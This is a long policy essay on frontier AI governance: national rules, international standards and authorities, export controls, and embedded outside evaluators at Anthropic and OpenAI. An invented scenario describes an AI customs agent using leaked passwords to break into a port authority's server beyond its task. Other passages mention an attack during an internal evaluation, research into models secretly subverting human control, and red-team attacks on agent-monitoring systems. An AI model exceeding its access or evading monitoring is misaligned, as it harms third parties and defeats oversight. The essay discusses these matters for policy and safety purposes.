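- Developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would have to publish serious incidents that their models cause.
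- Government agencies, or third parties with a government licence, would carry out mandatory tests and audits. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release and also its training or use inside the company, following clear procedures.

The extension to internal models is the biggest change, because Amodei's promise at the UN covered only the technology that Anthropic releases. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic has begun such internal assessments itself.

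Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports both principles but doubts that they would constrain companies in practice. He notes that the major companies already test their models before release, and argues that a duty to test adds little unless failure has consequences. He also asks who will audit the risk reports and decide whether they are good enough, and does not know how to specify a report that a company couldn't game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety document to satisfy California's law while following a different one in practice.

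Amodei answers the first complaint with the power to block, a serious consequence. But "unacceptable risk" doesn't specify how much risk is too much. An agency that stopped a training run on that basis alone would soon be in court, where the company could argue that its rival's model had done no better on some other test. The agency would need a common test and a published limit. International standards could supply the test, though each government would still have to choose the limit.

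OpenAI also wants binding national rules. Lehane calls for mandatory requirements that depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few frontier laboratories. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law includes a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. OpenAI says the international standards would not impose this kind of review.

The American review would be fairly weak, though. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through by default. More broadly, the institute criticizes the blueprint for presenting its obligations as a list when the important ones depend on things that somebody has to put in place first. Amodei's version would let the agency block a release, which is the largest difference between the two companies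 on national law.

### A floor or an override

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have produced frontier safety legislation ahead of Congress. A new federal law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could override state legislation, which is called preemption. Both companies want a federal law, but they disagree about which of these it should do.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He would also leave liability law unchanged, so a company that complied with every safety rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. His main reason is urgency. In 2025 he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because there was no federal law to replace them.

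In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported overriding state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework covers the same risks. Until then, it wants states to adopt similar rules, which Congress could later turn into federal law. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" and adds that harmonised rules can still change. For instance, he endorsed a California bill to approve independent risk assessors, although OpenAI would prefer that the federal government set the requirements for them.

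One argument for a federal override of state AI laws is that a developer might otherwise bear the cost of satisfying fifty regulators. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also argues that states should not handle major national security risks or highly technical reviews, because federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, made a more cautious case in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He proposed federal transparency rules and a three-year "learning period" during which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law, while courts applied existing liability law to any harm.

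Opponents of an override worry that Congress will pass something weak and then not return to the subject for years. That worry seems well founded because the field changes so quickly. A federal test that was strict in 2026 could be trivial by 2028, and under a full override no state could tighten it. Mowshowitz would accept only an override limited to the specific things a federal law already covers.

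Much of the dispute would go away if lawmakers treated how models are tested separately from the results they must achieve. Everyone gains when California, New York and Washington run the same test and record the result in the same way, and the states could still require a better result or faster incident reports. OpenAI recommends the same arrangement between countries, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't also work within the United States.

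A state's power to block training is the difficult case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so by ordering a training run to stop, California could decide the matter for the whole country, and in effect for every other country that uses the model. Amodei's phrase "most areas" leaves room for an exception here. A reasonable compromise would keep state rules on disclosure, auditing and liability, but let a federal agency decide whether to stop a training run, provided the agency exists and has the staff to make that decision.

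### One model in three countries

An invented example shows what shared standards would change. A company in country A develops an agent that handles customs paperwork. Country A's safety institute tests it 200 times, and in four runs the agent uses a password it found to get into a system outside its task. The developer adds a safeguard and releases the agent. A freight company in country B starts using it. Some months later, the agent cannot obtain a form it needs, so it uses a leaked password to enter a port authority's server in country C, where it changes some records and stops unloading for a day.

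Without shared standards, nobody has all the facts. A's institute knows about the four test runs but has no agreed way to tell anyone abroad. B's institute may have tested the same agent with other tools and found nothing. C sees a break-in from an address in B and treats it as an ordinary crime, much as Hugging Face did in July. C's investigators ask B for help, and weeks may pass before anyone suspects the freight company's software.

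With shared standards, A's institute records the four runs as a near-miss, along with the version of the model, its tools and its safeguards. B's regulator reads the entry and can tell companies to keep the agent away from stored passwords and to log what it does. That might prevent the incident. If it doesn't, C reports the break-in on the common form, the break-in is severe enough to alert other countries, and the agent can be identified from B's logs. A can compare the incident with its old test results and learn that the safeguard failed. Other countries that use the agent learn of the problem within days.

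| Country | Learns without shared standards | Learns with them | May do, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the developer is | Its own test results; perhaps nothing about the port | That the behaviour from its tests has caused harm abroad | Order the developer to fix or withdraw the model, if A's law allows it |
| B, where the customer is | Its own tests, if it ran any; later, a police request from C | A's near-miss, before or soon after the agent goes into use | Restrict or suspend use within B |
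| C, where the harm occurs | That somebody in B broke into a port | Which agent did it, and that it had done something similar in tests | Investigate, block the agent within C, and ask A and B to act |

The last column is the same in both cases because the standards would give no country new powers. C cannot make the developer retrain its model, however good the report. A can do so only if it has passed a law like the one Amodei wants. Better information would help countries use their existing powers sooner and on firmer evidence, and B could write a law that suspends any agent after an incident of a given severity.

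The arrangement could also fail in several ways. C will not fill in the AI form unless it realises that an AI system was involved. If a criminal had planted the instruction to enter the port's server, a country using the American definition might not count the event. The developer might also not tell the port about the break-in. OpenAI supports a duty to notify victims when a model breaks into their systems, but Lehane describes this duty as covering incidents during development or evaluation, and the customs agent was already in commercial use.

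### Standards without duties

Critics can fairly object that a developer under pressure to release a model will ignore a standard that nobody enforces. OpenAI's plan imposes no duties by itself, and the American guidance issued in October is also voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance asks companies to share details of incidents and near-misses with the NSA and with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the least reason to share those details.

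The reply is that legal duties need standards to refer to. A law cannot require "the agreed test for loss of control" before one exists, and the American trouble with defining a cyber incident shows the problems that can arise when the duty comes first. Standards can also gain force without a new statute. If courts ask whether a developer took reasonable care, as Amodei wants them to, they can compare its conduct with a published standard. A company that skipped a test all its competitors ran would have to explain why.

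The objection still applies to a government that adopts the standards and does nothing more. OpenAI largely concedes this, since Lehane writes that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Governments might also treat years of technical talks as a reason to delay legislation. They could write the basic duties into law now, with interim tests, and replace the tests as the institutes agree on better ones.

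### Who writes the tests

The companies that know most about frontier models also sell them, and a developer can bias a test in its own favor without cheating. A standard that required developers to be able to recall every copy of a model would fail any model that people can download, however harmless. A standard that relied on reading a model's written reasoning would favor companies whose models produce it in a readable form. A severity scale that put less weight on events in internal tests would make the July attack seem less serious than it was.

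OpenAI says the people developing the standards should consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. It already takes part in several standards efforts, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes its work with Appia, an initiative that aims to make safety practices carry over between organisations and jurisdictions. The practical case for involving companies is strong, because few outsiders have run a frontier training process or watched a large group of agents at work.

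A company can explain how its models fail without deciding which failures count. In OpenAI's disclosure framework, researchers report misalignment to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. That procedure is sensible within a company but would be a poor model for an international one. The institutes should set the severity levels and pass marks themselves, keep some test questions secret from every developer, and try each draft test on several companies' models, including open ones, before adopting it. If a draft ranks its main author's products surprisingly high, the institutes should find out why.

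### American leadership

OpenAI argues that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because it is at the forefront of AI and has influence in finance, trade, defence and technology. OpenAI warns that if the United States holds back, it may watch "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system take hold around it", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*. OpenAI adds that American leadership now will decide whether advanced AI strengthens the networks the United States and its allies already have.

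This is a good way to persuade Washington but not Beijing, because a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the standards are meant to extend American influence. The list of institutes OpenAI wants to build on also includes none from China. Allies have reasons for caution too. A country that lost access to Anthropic's best models because of a single American order in June may not want Washington to manage the incident reports as well.

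There are also doubts about whether the American institute can do the job. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him. The remaining staff reportedly spent much of the crisis that followed the release of Anthropic's Mythos model under a stop-work order, unable even to communicate with other agencies.

On the other hand, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, and standards that the US government ignored would do little to constrain them. Joining would also commit other countries to little, since each would decide for itself what to adopt. Some countries have started without the United States. In November six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which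 includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody yet knew how the promises would be enforced.

So the United States has to take part, but it doesn't have to be in charge. The institutes could divide the work, with one country's institute leading on tests for cyberattacks and another's on the incident form. No single government would be able to change a definition or shut down the exchange of reports. Washington would have less control over the result, and other governments would have more reason to use it.

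## Whether there should be an international authority for AI

Safety institutes that share their tests can warn one another about a model, but none can compel a developer in another country to act. Some executives have therefore proposed an international body with powers of its own. They often compare it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. OpenAI has used this comparison since 2023, but it now proposes a body with less power.

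### OpenAI's proposals, 2023 to 2026

Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described the strongest version of such an authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a model and set security requirements for it. It could also back an agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year.

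The three founders wanted to introduce the scheme in stages. Companies would first adopt parts of it voluntarily, then individual countries would implement it, and the agency would come last. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The founders did not name the agency's members or say what would happen to a company or country that turned inspectors away.

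This authority would have been more powerful than the real IAEA, which cannot order a country to close a reactor. If a country breaks its promises, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, where a single veto can block a penalty.

Altman returned to the idea in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, and especially to respond rapidly when circumstances change. He listed no powers for it this time. In the same speech he argued for sharing control of AI widely, even though some things would then go wrong, because he saw the alternative as one enormous and permanent mistake. An agency that could restrict every frontier model would concentrate a lot of control, and Altman did not explain how to reconcile that with sharing control widely.

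The version he took to the G7 in June was closer to a club. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies at the lunch had come together around a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He hoped its standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models, which the US government had interrupted a few days earlier. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis. It cannot fine a bank or a country, and its recommendations take effect only when its members carry them out.

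Altman set out his plan in the Financial Times on 1 July, proposing "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts. The forum would analyse the capabilities and risks of AI impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Countries that accepted the standards would get stable access to the most advanced models in return, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026). Companies in those countries would have to pass regular certification to keep their access, the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported.

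The main penalty in this plan is losing access, and it falls on customers. A Portuguese bank that failed its certification would lose the model it relies on. Altman also wrote that the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against unsafe racing, but a company that makes its own frontier model has no reason to fear losing access to one. To restrain OpenAI, the forum would need another threat, such as closing its members' markets to a developer that broke the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes access to markets as part of the leverage in Altman's plan. That threat would be serious if enough members were willing to go without the model.

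*OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's 21 September call for an American-led coalition. OpenAI's standards paper, published the same day, leaves the work to existing institutes. Over three years, OpenAI's proposals went from inspectors who could restrict a model, to a forum that could withhold one, to shared tests that each government may use as it likes. During the same period, the dangers OpenAI described came much closer. One reasonable explanation for the change is that governments can agree on tests in months, while an inspectorate probably needs a treaty. The founders had also always put voluntary steps first. Still, the 2026 proposals do not appear to include the powers proposed in 2023.

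### Hassabis's joint laboratory and testing body

Hassabis's favourite model used to be CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states jointly funds and runs. According to notes on an interview with him, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he thought a "CERN for AI" was still the best path for the last few years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. At Davos in January 2026 he called this his dream, with the world's best scientists taking the final steps together, slowly and rigorously.

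He also doubted that governments could manage it. In an interview with Axios (2025), he said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and cited climate change as a sign of how hard such agreement is to reach. Four months later, he called international cooperation necessary but "difficult" in the current geopolitical context, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025).

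Hassabis's July 2026 plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, starts with an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding, and independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would have seats on the board. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would also oversee the new body.

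The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily give the body these models up to 30 days before release. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would gradually develop secret tests so that developers couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough.

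This would be a national regulator, but Hassabis would apply its rules to frontier models from any country, open or closed. Few companies could afford to be shut out of the American market. That threat is much weaker against a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. The regulator could stop American companies from offering the model, but the file would still be on the internet, and the developer may never have expected to earn anything in America.

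Other governments would have no say in the rules at first. Hassabis hopes the American framework will prompt them to agree on shared standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would listen to an American body. Axios raised a domestic concern, that the big companies already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers mostly don't. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would help most start-ups, though not any that catch up with Google.

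### Four kinds of institution

These plans draw on quite different institutions. Chatham House notes that researchers have considered borrowing features from the IAEA and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. It also describes a coalition inspired by CERN as an increasingly prominent idea.

| Form | Mandate | Members | Power to inspect | Power to sanction |
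|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, such as the IPCC or the UN's AI panel | Assess the evidence on capabilities and risks | Experts, usually from many countries | None; it depends on what others publish or volunteer | None |
| Standards forum, as in Altman's 2026 plan | Agree on tests and certify those who meet them | Governments, with experts and others; led by the United States in Altman's plan | Only what members accept as part of certification | Loss of access to models or markets |
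| Inspectorate, as in OpenAI's 2023 post | Check that developers above a threshold keep the rules | States, including those where the developers are | Yes | The IAEA can report a state; OpenAI's version could also restrict a model |
| Joint laboratory, such as CERN | Do the research itself | The states that fund it, perhaps with companies | Only over its own work | It can keep its results from outsiders |

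A forum can have more power than its legal form suggests. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which hurts them in the financial markets. The commentary recommends comparable enforcement for AI and a role for civil society in writing the standards. But a blacklist works because rich countries control most of international finance and poorer ones need it. An AI blacklist would most need to influence the United States and China, which already have the most advanced models.

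Unlike the other three, a joint laboratory would try to end the race by merging the competitors. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes such a project as pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort. This would be difficult because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to hand over their most valuable secrets. CERN's members can share everything they learn about the Higgs boson because that knowledge has no commercial or military use.

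Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* uses the same name for a less ambitious proposal. It describes a laboratory led by the European Union, with one to five computing hubs, that would be open to partnerships with like-minded countries outside the EU. According to the Centre's *Building CERN for AI*, the laboratory's work would range from research on understanding models and making them reliable to new hardware and applications. Such a laboratory could do a lot of good safety research, but it would not remove the pressure to race, because it would join the existing developers instead of replacing them.

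An inspectorate could also enforce a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. This would mean giving up far more than any of the executives has proposed, but it would make the inspectors' work easier in one respect. They would only have to verify that nobody was training a model above a given size, whereas under OpenAI's 2023 proposal they would have to judge whether each new model was safe, which no one can yet do reliably.

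### Testing the nuclear comparison

The case for an "IAEA for AI" assumes that AI resembles nuclear technology in four ways: it depends on a scarce physical input, inspectors can detect the dangerous activity, only a few actors can carry it out, and countries will accept inspection in exchange for the benefits.

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Frontier training uses enormous numbers of them, few factories can make them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced ones. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way". But they also wrote that superintelligence becomes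 cheaper to build each year, so a fixed limit on chips would miss more and more dangerous projects. Chips also have many harmless uses. A finished model is a file, so unlike stolen uranium, a stolen model can be copied without limit. An authority that counted chips could help control who trains frontier models, but it would be little use once a model had leaked.

The comparison with the IAEA is weaker on detection. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can wipe surfaces with a cloth and find particles that show how far the plant has enriched its uranium. Even with access to declared sites, the IAEA missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme in the 1980s. A large data centre is easy to find because of its size and power supply, but an outside observer can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. SiliconANGLE made this objection to Altman's forum.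 Inspectors would need access to the company's machines and records, and even those may not be enough. OpenAI took eight days to notice the July attack, and an inspector who relied on what the company knew would not have noticed it sooner.

The small number of frontier AI builders would, at least for now, give an AI authority an advantage over the IAEA, which deals with hundreds of sites. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. The OpenAI founders warned that the number of builders was rising quickly, but an authority could start with fewer than a dozen companies.

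An international AI authority would have to concentrate on the United States and China, because they have the frontier developers. The IAEA, however, mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep theirs, including the United States and China, and those states choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. A better precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases without involving an international agency.

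The remaining assumption concerns the bargain in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. Altman's plan of July 2026 copies this closely by offering models in exchange for compliance. The offer could appeal to the many countries that can't build a frontier model, but they would have to trust the supplier, which the June order against Anthropic has made harder. Countries that can download a good enough Chinese model would also have less reason to accept conditions. The nuclear bargain has also backfired. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country with access to a frontier model could similarly use its answers to train a model of its own, a practice called distillation.

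Another mismatch, which the executives rarely mention, is that the IAEA's inspectors look for governments that cheat on purpose, whereas a developer that loses control of its model has had an accident. The closer comparison is the agency's work on nuclear accidents, where its powers are much weaker. It publishes safety standards that are generally not binding, and it sends teams of experts when a country invites them. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments negotiated a convention on nuclear safety, but it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and gives nobody a right to inspect a reactor.

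The nuclear comparison is a stronger argument for an authority over countries that want to use frontier AI than for one over the countries that make it. Amodei uses the comparison more cautiously than Altman. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likened current models to aircraft, but added that AI might soon be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need tougher rules. It would be late to start negotiating then, because international agreements take years. The IAEA opened nearly four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970.

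### Who should belong

Altman and Hassabis both want the United States to lead, which would be the quickest way to begin. But Altman said in New Delhi that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". ECO noted the tension between his wish to spread the benefits of AI and the central role he gives to one government. A US-led forum would be less centralised than the present arrangement, in which Washington decides alone, but only if the other members could outvote the United States or at least appeal against its decisions. Altman's plan, as reported, does not specify how the forum would vote.

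Amodei proposes a coalition with membership based on political systems, starting with democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and spread the economic benefits among themselves. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would keep chips from adversaries to make joining more attractive. Less like-minded countries could join later if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

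Those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so it is hard to imagine China joining under its present government. In his September essay, Amodei partly addressed this by treating talks with authoritarian governments as a separate step. He wrote that the United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with those governments as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously, and that the steps need not happen strictly in order. China could therefore agree to limits on dangerous AI without ever joining the coalition.

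In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) argues that international governance of AI should include all countries. He says an engineered disease or a model that escapes control would cross the coalition's borders. He also argues that a closed group can't see what happens in the countries it excludes, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they did not help to write. The nuclear treaties and the IAEA, he notes, included rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, with a prominent role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks, many of which have weak health systems and poor cyber defences. China has also promoted a body open to all countries.

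Ryan is right about legitimacy, but joining a treaty does not by itself ensure that a country will admit inspectors. North Korea belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years and still built a bomb. Ryan cites the talks on biological weapons inspections, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work, as a reason to start designing inspections early. Their collapse also shows that one powerful government can block a universal agreement.

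The right membership depends on what the body is for. To prevent loss of control during training, it most needs the United States and China, since an agreement between those two alone would cover most frontier development. A body with 190 members would miss much of that development if either country were absent. For incident reports and protection against misuse, every additional country helps, because people use the models everywhere. The IAEA's history suggests a way to start with a small group and still bring in other important countries. A small group of mostly Western governments drafted its statute, and the Soviet Union and India joined the negotiations before the text was final. A US-led group could draft the rules for an AI body in the same way, as long as it invited China while the rules could still change.

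### Export controls and talks with China

Amodei wants to talk to China and also to deny it advanced chips. In an essay at the end of November, he argued that the United States could get "the best of both worlds" by combining regulation at home with strict controls, The National reported. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop Chinese users from renting foreign data centres, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, and crack down on distillation. He asked Congress to tighten the controls by passing the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

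His reasoning starts from computing power. In a paper on what AI leadership could look like in 2028, Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credits export controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' substantial lead. American companies can slow down for safety without being overtaken if China is well behind, but if it is close, each month of delay risks losing the lead, and Congress will be reluctant to take that risk. Export controls could therefore make a domestic slowdown politically possible before any agreement with China. They also give the United States something to offer in a negotiation.

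The most serious objection is that a government is unlikely to cooperate with rivals who are openly trying to keep it weak. The Decoder called Amodei's plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei wrote in June that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese leader who believed this would see an agreement that froze the American lead as close to surrender.

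The Cold War offers some support for Amodei. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed, and still signed major arms control treaties with Moscow during that time. But by then the Soviet nuclear arsenal roughly matched the American one, so the Soviet Union could accept limits without falling behind. China would have to accept limits on AI from a weaker position. The chip controls also target the technology under negotiation, whereas the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

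The controls could also damage inspection in a more practical way. Chips are the best thing for an AI authority to count, as long as a few known companies make them. If China cannot buy foreign chips, it will buy smuggled ones and build its own industry, and both would make it harder for outside inspectors to know how many chips it has. Beijing might also suspect that any inspector was really there to enforce the American embargo.

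The two policies have coexisted so far while cooperation has been limited. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the export controls stayed in force. Exchanging warnings requires little of either side. Letting foreigners into one's most advanced data centres is a far bigger concession, and China would expect a great deal in return. Chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer. Amodei's three bills would make them harder to offer, because a president can relax an order during a negotiation much more easily than an act of Congress.

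## Checking that promises are kept

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that independent assessors work inside the frontier companies and check whether the companies keep their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let some assessors in, on quite different terms. Checking a promise between two governments is harder. Researchers have worked out what inspectors would need to know, but much of the equipment they would need to find out does not exist yet.

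### Embedded evaluators

Outside testing of a model usually takes place shortly before release. The developer gives a testing group access to the finished model for a few days or weeks, and the group reports how the model behaved. These tests provide some information about the model but very little about the company. For example, they can't show whether staff skipped a safety review three months earlier, or whether a training run the company says it has paused is still going.

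Amodei wanted each company to give a team from an organisation such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. It would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

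Anthropic committed itself straight away and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. On 12 September, Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By the end of November, Amodei had made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for American legislation.

### What Anthropic has granted

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes closest to the plan. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News'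 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR publishes reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these reports, but it can require redactions in a few narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld text.

Other evaluators get less. Reuters describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

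- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. On these terms SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- At the top level, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights. So far only METR does.

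### What OpenAI has granted

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations and lists protocols for matters such as resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out each organisation's separate task. The limits in the table come mostly from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

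| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards good results) | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
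| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

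Conversations with staff are more restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These restrictions protect OpenAI against gossip, but also give it a say over some of the most useful evidence an insider could offer, such as an account of managers telling people to ignore a safety rule.

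Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Transluce said its pilot did not offer employee-like access, and that Apollo said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A more basic problem, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.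 Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list.

The July attack is a useful test of these terms. It happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, so METR's team, with access only to records from a single training run, would probably not have seen it. Apollo's plan to examine internal use would have had a better chance of detecting it, unless OpenAI reads that plan as narrowly as Meinke says. Evaluators with general access to monitoring records could have seen the warning signs that OpenAI reportedly missed in the preceding weeks, though they would still have had to recognise them.

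### What the evaluators have published

Apollo's reports will probably not appear before March 2027, so most of the evidence comes from METR's earlier and more limited work. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its reviews in spring 2026, METR read a report with five passages that were redacted from the public version, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

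METR updated its original spring review to account for changes Anthropic was expected to make to its report. METR (2026) promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinion. Revising an argument after an outside review suggests that a company at least takes the review seriously.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. If one or two outsiders can find weaknesses in three weeks, the companies' own testing is missing some, and more outside testing would be worthwhile.

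METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment (20 October) and on automated research (5 November). Both reviews appeared within three weeks of the announcement about employee-like access and followed a format that METR had used for a year, so they are weak evidence of what the new access adds. But publication does have some effect. NPR notes that a recent report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development raised concern in the field and prompted some people to call for new regulation.

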